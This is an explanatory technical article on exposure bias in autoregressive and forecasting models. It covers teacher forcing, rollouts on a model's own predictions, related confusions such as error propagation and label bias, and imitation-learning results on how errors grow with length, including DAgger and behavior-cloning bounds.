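# Exposure bias: training on true histories, running on a model's own predictions, and the remedies

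## How sequence models are trained and how they are run

Exposure bias is a mismatch between how a sequence model is trained and how it is used. A sequence model predicts the next element of a sequence, such as the next word of a text or the next hour's temperature, from the elements before it. During training, those earlier elements come from real data. In use, they include the model's own predictions, so a mistake in one prediction becomes part of the input to the next. Many researchers think this mismatch makes long outputs go wrong, and they have proposed changes to training to prevent it. Others doubt that it does much harm, at least in language models.

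### Predicting one step at a time

An autoregressive model produces a sequence one element at a time, each conditioned on the elements before it. Most large language models work this way, and their elements are tokens, meaning words or pieces of words. The method rests on the chain rule of probability, which splits the probability of a whole sequence into one factor per step:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

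Here $x_{<t}$ stands for everything before step $t$, which I will call the history. In an example from *Working with Sequences*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, a model assigns probability 0.05 to "the" as the first word, 0.01 to "cat" after "the", and 0.2 to "sat" after "the cat". The phrase "the cat sat" then has probability 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.0001.

The chain rule is exact, so a model with the correct probabilities after every possible history would generate sequences with the correct frequencies, and exposure bias would not arise. Real models' probabilities are only approximate, and they are more accurate after some histories than after others.

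Training adjusts the model's parameters, written $\theta$, to make the recorded sequences as probable as possible. In practice this means minimizing the negative log-likelihood, also called the cross-entropy loss:

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

For "the cat sat" the three terms are about 3.0, 4.6 and 1.6, so the least expected word accounts for half the loss.

Another way to read this loss uses KL divergence. The KL divergence from a distribution $P$ to a distribution $Q$, written $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$, is the average of $\log(P(x)/Q(x))$ over sequences $x$ drawn from $P$. It is zero only when the two distributions agree, and it usually changes if $P$ and $Q$ swap places, because the average is then over sequences drawn from $Q$.

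With enough data, minimizing the log-likelihood loss amounts to minimizing the KL divergence from the data to the model, since the two quantities differ by a constant that the model cannot affect. The chain rule splits this divergence by step as well:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|p_\theta)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim P}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

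The problem starts with the subscript under the $\mathbb{E}$, which means that the histories come from $P$, the real data. A history that never occurs in the real data has no weight in the sum, so the loss is the same whatever the model predicts after it.

Forecasting models for physical systems have the same structure, with numbers in place of words. The simplest form is $x(t+1)=f(x(t))$, where $x(t)$ describes the state of the system at time $t$, which may be one temperature or millions of values on a weather grid. Training picks the $f$ that minimizes the average of $\|x(t+1)-f(x(t))\|^2$ over recorded pairs of successive states. This is equivalent to maximizing log-likelihood if the next state is assumed to follow a bell curve of fixed width centered on the forecast. Here too, every $x(t)$ that goes into $f$ during training comes from the record, so the loss measures the squared one-step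 error, which is the error of the next prediction when the history is true.

### Teacher forcing

Teacher forcing is the practice of training a model to make each prediction from the true preceding elements rather than its own outputs. The name comes from Williams and Zipser (1989), in *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks*. Recurrent networks carry an internal state from one step to the next, and their outputs can feed back in as inputs. Teacher forcing replaces such an output with the correct value, the "teacher signal", wherever one exists. Williams and Zipser describe the technique as already in frequent use, in a definition reproduced in Machine Learning Mastery's *What is Teacher Forcing for Recurrent Neural Networks?*

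Language models are still trained this way. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes how the model receives the correct tokens up to some position and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The training program scores the probability of the correct token, then appends that token to the history regardless of what the model would have chosen, and repeats the process at the next position. The book divides the training of a large language model into three stages. The first two, pretraining on huge text collections and instruction tuning on example responses, both use the cross-entropy loss. The third, preference alignment, rewards preferred responses over rejected ones and often uses text that the model itself has generated, so the mismatch between training and running the model is present in full only in the first two stages.

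Teacher forcing is efficient because the training data already contain the correct next word at every step, so nobody has to generate text during training or decide what should follow a wrong word. It is also stable, because a wrong prediction for the third word does not change the input used to predict the fourth. An untrained model's outputs are close to random, and if they were fed back in as inputs, most early training would be on gibberish.

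In 1994, Tsung and Cottrell noted that recurrent networks usually needed teacher forcing to learn periodic signals at all. They listed this as a difficulty, along with the lack of any known way to ensure that the trained trajectory was stable, meaning that a network pushed slightly off it would return.

Critics object to the reset at every step. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues that it cuts the causal link between an error and its consequences. The next input is correct however bad the prediction was, so training does not reflect that some mistakes are much harder to continue from than others.

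Teacher forcing also lets transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current large language models, train on every position in a text at once, which is probably its decisive advantage for them. This works because the training text is complete before training begins, and a transformer computes its output at each position directly from the tokens up to that position, without carrying an internal state from step to step. One pass over a thousand-token document therefore yields about a thousand scored predictions. A causal mask stops the model from copying the answer. As *Encoder-Decoder Transformer* explains, the first position has access only to a start marker, the second to the start marker and the first token, and so on.

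Generation, by contrast, has to produce tokens one at a time, because computing token 501 requires token 500. A thousand new tokens therefore take about a thousand passes through the model. Training on the model's own outputs brings some of this serial work back into training, which is a large part of why practitioners have tolerated the mismatch.

### Running the model on its own predictions

A rollout is a run of many steps in which the model takes its own outputs as inputs. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate one with the prompt "So long and thanks for". In their example, which omits most of the vocabulary, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next word, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

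At the first step, the input is the prompt, which a person wrote, so conditions are the same as in training. If the model samples "all", the second input is "So long and thanks for all". The training data may well contain this phrase word for word, so there is still little or no mismatch. The model then assigns "the" a probability of 0.77.

Now suppose that the first draw is "that" instead. "So long and thanks for that" departs from the Douglas Adams title, but it is good English, and real text contains many phrases like it. If an unlucky second draw then adds "the", the third input becomes "So long and thanks for that the". Hardly anyone writes this, so training gave the model almost no practice at continuing from it, and the fourth input will contain this phrase plus whatever token the model adds next. The inputs therefore stop matching training only when the history becomes one that real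 text rarely or never contains. A token does not cause the mismatch merely because the model generated it or because it differs from a reference text.

A hypothetical temperature forecast illustrates the same process with numbers. The air starts the evening at 20 °C, and each hour it cools by 10 percent of the difference between its current temperature and 10 °C. The trained model has learned a slightly wrong rule, in which the air cools by only 8 percent of that difference.

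| Hour | True temperature | Forecast from the true previous value (error) | Forecast from the model's own previous value (error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.00 | 19.20 (0.20) | 19.20 (0.20) |
| 2 | 18.10 | 18.28 (0.18) | 18.46 (0.36) |
| 3 | 17.29 | 17.45 (0.16) | 17.79 (0.50) |
| 4 | 16.56 | 16.71 (0.15) | 17.16 (0.60) |

The third column shows what training measures, and it looks fine throughout, but a user gets the results in the last column. The two columns first differ at hour 2, because the rollout's input is 19.20 instead of the true value, 19.00. About half of the error at that hour is new, and the rest comes from the hour before. In this example, inherited errors shrink a little at each step because the rule pulls every temperature toward 10 °C. Under a rule that magnified small differences, they would grow, and the rollout would be far less accurate.

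An input of 19.20 °C is ordinary, and a model that takes a single number may never receive an input unlike those in its training data, but a model that takes several numbers can. *Working with Sequences* describes a model that predicts each value from the last four. The first forecast uses four measurements, the second uses three measurements and one forecast, and from the fifth onward the model uses only its own forecasts. Forecasts tend to be smoother than real readings, so the training records may never have contained four such smooth values in a row.

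An experiment in the same chapter shows why a failed rollout needs careful diagnosis. It fits a linear model of this four-value kind to a noisy sine wave and measures the mean squared error at several horizons, or numbers of steps ahead. In one run the error was 0.048 at one step, 0.049 at four, 0.066 at sixteen and 0.246 at sixty-four, about half the variance of the whole series. Dive into Deep Learning attributes nearly all of this growth to the model having learned to average the last four values, rather than to small errors compounding. Averaging works well for one-step prediction because the wave moves by at most 0.01 per step while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. In a rollout, though, the average stays roughly where it is while the wave moves on. Learning how the wave bends would barely have reduced the one-step training error, so the model never learned it.

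### The name and the argument

The term "exposure bias" comes from *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015), which covers summarization, translation and image captioning. By the paper's definition, a model has exposure bias if during training it sees only real data and never has to continue from words it predicted itself. Training maximizes $p_\theta(w\mid w_t,h_{t+1})$, where $w_t$ is the true current word and $h_{t+1}$ is the network's internal state. Generation instead uses $p_\theta(w\mid w_t^g,h_{t+1})$, where $w_t^g$ is a word the model generated.

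Ranzato and colleagues also criticized the usual loss for scoring one word at a time, while evaluators judge whole outputs, for instance by BLEU, a score for how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference. This problem is easy to confuse with exposure bias, but a model could have either one without the other. In the same year, *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* described the same gap between training and use, and proposed to close it by gradually replacing true previous tokens with the model's own during training.

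The definition only describes inputs, so concluding that teacher forcing is a flawed way to train requires a further argument. The usual one has hardly changed in a decade. *Hierarchical Latent Prediction for Language Models* (2026) states in one sentence that transformers rely on their previous outputs during generation, which leads to compounding errors that could degrade long texts. Stated in full, the argument has four premises.

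1. The inputs at run time differ from the inputs in training. For an imperfect model this is almost true by definition, but the size of the difference is an empirical matter. Text from a strong language model may be statistically very close to the text it learned from.

2. The model predicts worse on those inputs. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* takes the strongest line here, that on histories without support in the training data a model's behavior "inevitably degenerates into hallucination". As a general rule this seems too strong. Almost any prompt of a few dozen words is new to a language model, and models cope with new prompts all day. If self-generated histories are harmful, it has to be because of something more specific than novelty.

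3. The resulting errors accumulate, so that total error grows faster than in proportion to length because earlier errors cause later ones. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) offers a measurement for a student model that had learned to imitate another model's probabilities. On 1,000 held-out examples with responses of more than 100 tokens, it adds up the KL divergence between the two models token by token, once along the reference text and once along the student's own. The gap between the two sums widens with length. But a running total widens even if every token adds the same small amount, so a widening gap does not by itself establish accumulation. It also matters what counts as an error. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) analyzes models that reason step by step and judges them only on the final token, a standard under which a rollout can stray in the middle and still succeed.

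4. Training on the model's own outputs repairs the problem. This could fail even if everything before it holds, because such training might bring faults of its own. Success is also hard to interpret. The method that Ranzato and colleagues proposed beat standard training on all three of their tasks, but it changed the loss as well as the inputs, so the improvement does not reveal how much of the original trouble was exposure bias.

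## What exposure bias is, and what it is often confused with

Ranzato and colleagues defined exposure bias by what a model sees during training, so a model either has it or doesn't. Every model trained purely by teacher forcing has it, including models that write well. To find out how much harm it does, researchers need to measure how much worse a model predicts on its own histories than on true ones.

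### A definition with a number in it

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, start from the loss on a single prediction. After a given history, this loss is the KL divergence from the true next-token probabilities to the model's:

$$\ell(x_{<t})=\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)$$

They average it once over real histories and once over histories that the model generated. Exposure bias is the difference, added up over the steps:

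$$\mathrm{EB}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim p_\theta}\big[\ell(x_{<t})\big]-\mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim P}\big[\ell(x_{<t})\big]\Big)$$

Teacher forcing minimizes the second term and ignores the first. A perfect model has no exposure bias because both terms are zero. Perplexity, the usual score for language models, depends only on the average loss on real text, so two models with the same perplexity can have very different exposure bias.

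In a made-up example with two-token sequences, real sequences start with A 90 percent of the time and B 10 percent, while the model starts with A 80 percent of the time and B 20 percent. The model's loss on the second token is 0.01 after A and 0.5 after B, which it has seen less often. Its expected loss is then 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059 on true histories and 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.108 on its own, and the exposure bias is the difference, 0.049. If the loss were the same after A and B, the exposure bias would be zero no matter how often the model started with each. The exposure bias can also be negative. With the same losses after A and B as before, a model that started with A 95 percent of the time would have an expected loss of 0.0345 on its own histories, lower than the 0.059 on true ones.

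Exposure bias depends on both the model and the decoding method, which is how tokens are chosen from the model's predictions. For example, a program that always picked the most probable token would start every sequence with A. Arora and colleagues include both the model and the decoding method in their definition. *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) mainly uses plain random sampling, because methods that favor more probable tokens could hide the problem. It also divides one average by the other instead of subtracting, so its values above 1 indicate exposure bias.

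All these definitions are weakest when they need $P(\cdot\mid x_{<t})$ for a history that the model made up, because real text doesn't show what should follow "So long and thanks for that the". Researchers therefore use another model to approximate $P$. Arora and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, and *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* used the model that its student was imitating. But these models also learned from real text, so they may be least reliable on the histories where exposure bias should be largest.

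### Error propagation

Exposure bias is the gap between training on true histories and running on the model's own predictions, while error propagation is a process in which one wrong token causes others. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2018) distinguish the two in *Beyond Error Propagation in Neural Machine Translation*. Translation programs usually write from left to right, and the right half of their output tends to be worse. Many researchers had attributed this to accumulated mistakes, an explanation that Wu, Tan and colleagues question.

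Wu and colleagues also trained models to write from right to left. If accumulated mistakes were the main cause of the decline in quality, the left half, which these models write last, should be worse. It was still better in all three language pairs they tried. From German to English, the left half scored 9.41 BLEU and the right half 7.83, against 10.17 and 8.39 for the left-to-right model. In translations into Japanese, the right half was better whichever way the model wrote. They attribute this to grammar, because English tends to put the main subject first and its modifiers afterwards, Japanese does the reverse, and the part with the modifiers is harder to predict. A decline along the output may therefore have nothing to do with earlier errors.

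In a second test, Wu and colleagues fed the models the true preceding words during translation. BLEU rose in both halves of the translation, and it rose more in the half the model generated later. For German to English, the left-to-right model gained 0.54 on the left half and 0.86 on the right, and the right-to-left model gained 1.00 on the left and 0.62 on the right. They conclude that error propagation exists but that the literature overstates it. Even this test probably exaggerates error propagation, because a sentence has many good translations and the true preceding words reveal which one the reference uses. BLEU would rise even for a model that made no mistakes, and probably more in the later half, where the model has seen more of the reference.

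### Poor generalization

A model can also predict badly because a text is new to it. *Rethinking Exposure Bias In Language Modeling* (2019) tried to measure exposure bias by having a model complete sentence openings, some from its training data and some from unseen data. He et al. object that this measures the generalization gap, and they are right, because people wrote both sets of openings. A model that had memorized its training text could do badly on new human writing but well on its own output, which would consist of memorized sentences.

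*Generalization in Generation* (Schmidt, 2019) nevertheless argues that exposure bias is a form of poor generalization. Teacher forcing follows from the chain rule and maximum likelihood, so anyone who cares only about likelihood has no reason to train on generated histories. A model with enough capacity can also match its training distribution under teacher forcing. If people still dislike its output, the model must be failing to generalize by some other standard, usually one they have not stated. Likelihood on held-out text is a poor guide to that standard, because giving a certain probability to a sentence outside the test set lowers the model's score equally whether the sentence is sensible or garbled.

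On this view, more data or better regularization (any technique that discourages overfitting) might fix exposure bias without special training on generated histories. The definition above allows for this, since it does not depend on how the model was trained. Overfitting and exposure bias still need different tests, because held-out human text can reveal overfitting but contains no model-generated histories.

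### Label bias

Label bias comes from normalizing probabilities one step at a time. At each step, an autoregressive model's probabilities for the next element must add up to 1, so later evidence cannot lower the probability of an earlier choice.

Andor, Alberti and colleagues (2016), in *Globally Normalized Transition-Based Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a program that labels the words of a sentence. Every input is either "a b c", with the correct labels A B C, or "a b e", with the correct labels A D E. The program has to label b before it reads the next word. Whatever probability it gives to B, only the remainder is left for D, so

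$$p(\mathrm{ABC}\mid \mathrm{abc})+p(\mathrm{ADE}\mid \mathrm{abe})\le 1.$$

A globally normalized model instead scores whole label sequences and divides each score by the sum of all the scores. Once c arrives, A B C fits better than any sequence containing D, so both probabilities can come close to 1. When Andor and colleagues removed all information about upcoming words from a grammatical parser, the step-by-step version lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy, while the global version stayed close to the accuracy of their best model.

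The step-by-step program has trouble at b even though its history, the label A, is correct, so training it on its own outputs would not help, but letting it read the whole input first would. Translation models do read the whole input first. *An Empirical Investigation of Global and Local Normalization* (2019) accepts that they can avoid this kind of label bias in principle, but argues that an imperfect search for the best output creates a related bias.

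Ou (2022), in *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing*, traces label bias to the model itself and exposure bias to the way it is trained. Ou also thinks that label bias affects ordinary language models, and illustrates this with three training sentences: "Tom likes tea", "John likes tea" and "Alice like tea". A model that predicts each word from only the previous one gives "Alice likes tea" and "Tom like tea" the same probability, while a globally normalized model gives the first a higher probability. This example is weaker than the labeling one, because the tie arises from the first model giving every unseen word pair the same small probability. A step-by-step model with better estimates for unseen pairs could rank the two sentences correctly.

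### Likelihood as the wrong objective

Huszár (2015), in *How (Not) to Train Your Generative Model*, accepts that models often fail to recover from an unlikely opening, but attributes this to the training objective. Huszár also proves that scheduled sampling can lead a model away from the true distribution.

Maximum likelihood minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$, where $P$ is the real distribution and $Q$ is the model's. This heavily penalizes the model for giving low probability to anything that occurs in real data. Someone judging samples cares instead about whether each one looks plausible. Huszár represents this by the average of $-\log P(x)$ over samples from $Q$, which is how surprising the samples would be to a judge who knew $P$. Minimizing this average alone would favor a model that always produces the single most likely output. Subtracting the entropy of $Q$, which rewards variety, gives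 $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$.

The two directions differ most when the model is too simple for the data. Suppose the real values form two equal bell curves centered on −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the model can only produce a single bell curve. Minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$ matches the overall mean and variance of the data, which gives a curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of about 3.2. About 25 percent of its samples fall between −1 and 1, where only about 2 percent of real values lie. Minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ gives a curve that sits almost exactly on one of the two peaks. Nearly all its samples look real, but they miss the half of the data around the other peak.

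A likelihood-trained model of this kind produces implausible values on its very first draw, before it has fed anything back. Exposure bias cannot be the cause of that. For sequences, however, the two explanations are harder to separate, because the chain rule also applies to the reversed divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim Q}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(Q(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

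Under this objective, the histories come from the model, so switching to it would change both the inputs and the loss, as the method of Ranzato and colleagues did.

Huszár calls $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ impractical as a training objective because it requires the real probability of every sample, which a finite dataset does not supply. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) also links this objective to a known fault of reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning, which tend to settle on one way of solving a problem. Huszár blames the model's spread for bad samples, but *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the same spread as the reason that models can write valid sentences that were not in their training data. With enough data and a flexible enough model, both objectives lead to $Q=P$. Huszár's diagnosis is therefore most convincing for models that fit their data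 poorly, and it is unclear how much of it applies to today's large language models.

### Missing information

So far, the trouble has been that a model predicts badly after some histories although a right answer exists. In forecasting, the input may not contain enough information to settle the answer. Green, Abdallah and Silva Filho (2026), in *Exposure Bias as Epistemic Underidentification in Recursive Forecasting*, study models that receive only a short window of recent values, $x=(x_1,\dots,x_p)$, with the newest first. In a rollout, a predictor $g$ puts its forecast at the front of the window and drops the oldest value:

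$$T_g(x)=(g(x),x_1,\dots,x_{p-1}),\qquad \Phi_g(x)=g(T_g(x))$$

$T_g(x)$ is an induced state, an input created by feeding the model's own prediction back in. $\Phi_g(x)$ is the two-step forecast. Let $M$ be the support of the real data, roughly the set of windows that can occur in it. Let $g^*$ be the best one-step predictor under squared error, which outputs the average next value for each window.

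Their first theorem is that if some window $x$ in $M$ has an induced state $T_{g^*}(x)$ outside $M$, then there are two predictors $g_1$ and $g_2$ that both agree with $g^*$ on observed windows, and so have the same one-step risk (expected squared error), but whose two-step forecasts $\Phi_{g_1}(x)$ and $\Phi_{g_2}(x)$ differ. Because the induced state lies outside $M$, some small region around it contains no real windows. One can take $g_1=g^*$ and let $g_2$ be the same function except inside that region, where it outputs a different constant. No amount of one-step data can distinguish the two predictors, but the rollout lands in the region at its second step, where their outputs differ.

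In practice, the network's behavior in such a region depends on its architecture and training procedure, and it may behave well. The theorem also requires a region where real data never occurs, so it does not apply if noise makes every window possible, however unlikely. Even then, a model trained on a finite dataset would face much the same difficulty.

Green and colleagues also give a toy case in which the induced state is perfectly familiar and the model still gets it wrong. Each value in the series repeats the one from three steps earlier, $y_{t+1}=y_{t-2}$, but the predictor receives only the last two values. The data contain three situations:

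| Last three values, newest first | Window the predictor receives | True next value |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| 1, 1, −1 | (1, 1) | −1 |
| 0, 1, −1 | (0, 1) | −1 |

The window (1, 1) can be followed by different values, so the best one-step forecast is their average, 0. Feeding this forecast back turns the window into (0, 1). The predictor has learned from the third row that −1 follows (0, 1), so it forecasts −1. But in both situations that began with (1, 1), the value two steps ahead is 1, because it repeats the older 1 in the window. The correct target for (0, 1) is therefore −1 when the window is observed and 1 when the 0 is the model's own forecast.

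Training on induced states does not fix this by itself. If the two kinds of (0, 1) were equally common in training, the best single prediction would be 0, which is wrong for both. Averaging is part of the cause, since 0 never follows (1, 1) in the real series. A model that drew 1 or −1 at random would at least have produced a value that can.

The remedy that Green and colleagues examine is a provenance tag, a marker on each input value that shows whether it was observed or generated. The observed state (0, 1) gets the tags (0, 0) and the generated one gets (1, 0), so a predictor can learn −1 for the first and +1 for the second. Their second theorem gives the most that tags could achieve. For an induced state $Z$, tags $P$ and target $Y$, the lowest possible squared error falls by

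$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid Z,P]\,\big|\,Z\big)\big]\ge 0.$$

The reduction is above zero only if the same numbers require different average forecasts under different tags. They divide a teacher-forced predictor's avoidable error on induced states into three parts, and this reduction is one of them. Retraining the same kind of network on those states could remove another part, and removing the third would require a more flexible network.

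The tests used hourly electrical transformer temperatures (the ETTh1 dataset), a simulated chaotic series called Mackey-Glass, and weather measurements. Small networks received 20 values and forecast the next 20 by rollout. The table gives the mean squared error of scheduled sampling, with and without tags, divided by that of teacher forcing, so values below 1 are improvements. The ranges cover the early, middle and late parts of the forecast.

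| Series | Scheduled sampling | Scheduled sampling with tags |
|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 1.04 to 1.07 | 0.86 to 0.96 |
| Mackey-Glass | 0.89 to 0.97 | 0.87 to 1.04 |
| Weather | 0.98 to 1.00 | 0.98 to 1.58 |

Scheduled sampling made forecasts worse on ETTh1, the series where rollouts strayed furthest from real data, as measured by how easily a simple classifier could tell induced states from observed ones. If unfamiliar inputs were the whole problem, it should have helped most there. Training new networks on a fixed set of induced states also made forecasts worse on ETTh1, though it often helped on the other two series. Conflicting targets would explain this pattern, but the experiments do not isolate them. The evidence for tags is also weak, because the ETTh1 ratios vary by about 0.1 between runs and the weather ratios by 0.3 or more.

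Tags may also help a model reach states that are easier to forecast from, which could explain part of the tagged model's advantage on ETTh1. Green and colleagues took each trained model's induced states and had all the models forecast one step ahead from them. Deep into the rollout, states from the model with tags often gave lower errors for every model, including those trained without tags.

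## How fast errors can grow with length

Exposure bias may barely affect a long output or ruin most of it, depending largely on what happens after the first mistake. Bounds on the damage come from imitation learning, the study of how machines learn a task from an expert's demonstrations.

### Teacher forcing as imitation

Behavior cloning, the simplest method in imitation learning, uses supervised learning to train a program to predict an expert's recorded actions. To clone a driver, the program trains on camera images paired with steering angles. It learns a policy, a rule that gives an action for each state, which is whatever the program observes before acting. If the policy steers slightly wrong, the car drifts toward the edge of the road, where the training data has few examples because good drivers rarely go there.

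Next-token prediction is a special case of behavior cloning, as Rohatgi, Block and colleagues point out in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025). The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the environment only appends that token to the text. The expert is whatever process wrote the training text. Cloning that minimizes the log loss (the negative log-likelihood of the recorded actions) is the same procedure as teacher forcing. Theorems about cloned policies therefore apply to teacher forcing, as long as text meets their assumptions.

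### From Tε to T²ε

Suppose a task has $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and a cloned policy disagrees with a deterministic expert on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the states in the expert's runs. Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that the policy's expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most $T^2\varepsilon$.

A short argument shows why. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability of disagreement at step $t$ of an expert's run, so that the $\varepsilon_t$ average to $\varepsilon$. The policy and the expert behave identically until they first disagree, so the first disagreement falls at step $t$ with probability at most $\varepsilon_t$. It can then spoil that step and every later one, $T-t+1$ steps in all:

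$$\text{extra cost}\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\;\le\;T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\;=\;T^2\varepsilon$$

One factor of $T$ counts the places where a first mistake can happen, and the other counts the steps it can spoil.

Take $T=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, with the same risk at every step and a cost of 1 for each wrong step. If the policy repairs each error at once, the expected cost is $T\varepsilon=0.1$. If it never repairs the first error, step $t$ is right only when all of the first $t$ steps went right, and the expected cost is

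$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\big)=T-\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^T\big)}{\varepsilon}\approx 4.9.$$

The one-step error is the same in both cases, but the total error differs by a factor of 49. Over 1,000 steps, the totals are 1 and about 368. The total reaches the full $T^2\varepsilon$, which is 10 for the 100-step task, only if all the risk of failure is at the first step, as with a policy that fails there 10 percent of the time and nowhere else.

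Teacher forcing can produce this kind of growth. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, quote a 2006 example by Kääriäinen, in which a model learns to predict each output from the correct previous one. Run on its own outputs, it makes an expected

$$\frac{T}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon}+\frac12$$

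mistakes, or about 4.7 for the numbers above. The same formula describes a sequence of two symbols in which each symbol fixes the next, so that one slip makes everything after it wrong until a second slip happens to cancel the first.

In cases between immediate repair and no repair, the total cost depends on how much harm a single mistake can do. Let $\mu$ be the most that one wrong action can add to that cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. It measures recoverability, and a small $\mu$ means that recovery is easy. On a wide road $\mu$ may be a few steps' worth of cost, but beside a cliff it can be as large as $T$.

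Ross and colleagues prove that if a policy has error $\varepsilon$ on the states it visits itself, its total loss exceeds the expert's by at most $\mu T\varepsilon$. Their proof starts with the expert choosing every action and hands the steps to the policy one at a time. Each of the $T$ handovers changes one action, which adds at most $\mu$ times the probability that the policy and the expert disagree at that step. However, $\varepsilon$ is now the error on the policy's own states, which behavior cloning never measures.

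### DAgger

Ross and colleagues designed an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, to make that error small. It works as follows:

1. Record some of the expert's runs and train a policy on them.
2. Run the policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy on the whole collection, and go back to step 2.

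After a set number of rounds, the algorithm returns the policy that did best in validation. The expert can control some steps in early rounds, because a poor early policy tends to lead to states that a better one will never reach.

In one test, a program learned to steer in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track with no barriers. Recording more laps by the human expert did not help the cloned policy, because the laps were nearly alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned policy often got stuck against one. DAgger's policies learned to get free because they had been stuck in earlier rounds and the expert had labeled those states.

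Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, put the comparison in terms of data. Suppose the learner chooses from a finite set of policies $\Pi$ that contains the expert's, and has $n$ runs to learn from. Up to constant factors, the guarantees on extra cost are

$$\text{cloning, classical analysis: } \frac{T^2\log|\Pi|}{n},\qquad \text{DAgger: } \frac{\mu\,T\log|\Pi|}{n}.$$

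DAgger's error bound grows linearly with the task length $T$ if $\mu$ stays fixed. But if a single mistake can ruin everything that follows, $\mu$ is about $T$ and the advantage disappears.

The drawback of DAgger is the labeling in step 3. A driver has to say how to steer in images from a drive that someone else controlled, and for text someone has to decide what should follow "So long and thanks for that the". Occasionally the existing labels are enough. Ross and colleagues also trained a program to read handwritten words letter by letter, using its guess for the previous letter as one of the inputs. The correct label for each image is the same whatever the program guessed before. Accuracy was 82 percent without the previous letter, 83.6 percent with teacher forcing and 85.5 percent with DAgger. The gain is real but modest, on a task where a wrong guess for one letter does little to make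 the next harder to recognize.

### When cloning avoids the quadratic penalty

Foster and colleagues also show that the quadratic guarantee for cloning is often too pessimistic. For cloning with log loss, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{extra cost}\;\le\;\frac{8R\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $R$ is the most that a whole run can cost. If every step can cost up to 1, then $R=T$ and the bound is linear in length. It needs no recoverability and no further help from the expert, but it has three conditions. The expert must be deterministic, $\Pi$ must contain the expert's policy, and $\log|\Pi|$ must not grow with $T$. A policy that uses the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does, can meet the last condition. With separate parameters for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ grows in proportion to $T$ and the quadratic penalty returns.

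The argument is simplest when every candidate policy is deterministic. A candidate that disagrees with the expert somewhere in a fraction $q$ of whole runs has probability $(1-q)^n$ of matching all $n$ demonstrations. Log loss rules out any candidate that fails to match them all, because giving a recorded action probability zero makes the loss infinite. With a million candidates and 10,000 demonstrations, there is therefore at least a 99 percent chance that every remaining candidate has $q$ below $\ln(10^8)/10{,}000$, or about 0.0018. This bound on $q$ does not depend on the length of the runs, $T$. A disagreement can affect at most $T$ steps, so the expected extra cost is at most about $0.0018\,T$.

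This is consistent with the $T^2\varepsilon$ theorem, which starts from an error rate per step and multiplies by $T$ once because the first mistake can come at any step, and again for the steps it spoils. Foster and colleagues directly bound the chance of a mistake anywhere in the run, so they need only the second factor. The comparison holds the number of demonstrations fixed, though, and longer demonstrations contain more labeled steps.

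They also prove that no method, even one that can query the expert during training, can guarantee better than order $T/n$ in general under these conditions, even when $\mu=1$. So DAgger's practical advantages must come from other sources. In one of their examples, a two-step task, the expert's first action is too complicated to imitate from a reasonable amount of data, but a bad first action is easy to correct at the second step.

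Text violates the first condition, because many different words can follow the same history. For such stochastic experts, Foster and colleagues obtain a worst-case guarantee of order $T\sqrt{\log|\Pi|/n}$ when the penalty at each step can be as large as 1. The number of demonstrations needed to keep the extra penalty below a fixed number then grows with $T^2$, and interactive methods cannot avoid this in general. A recoverability condition reduces the growth to linear. If a judge gives the whole output a single score between 0 and 1, $T$ does not appear in the guarantee, regardless of recoverability.

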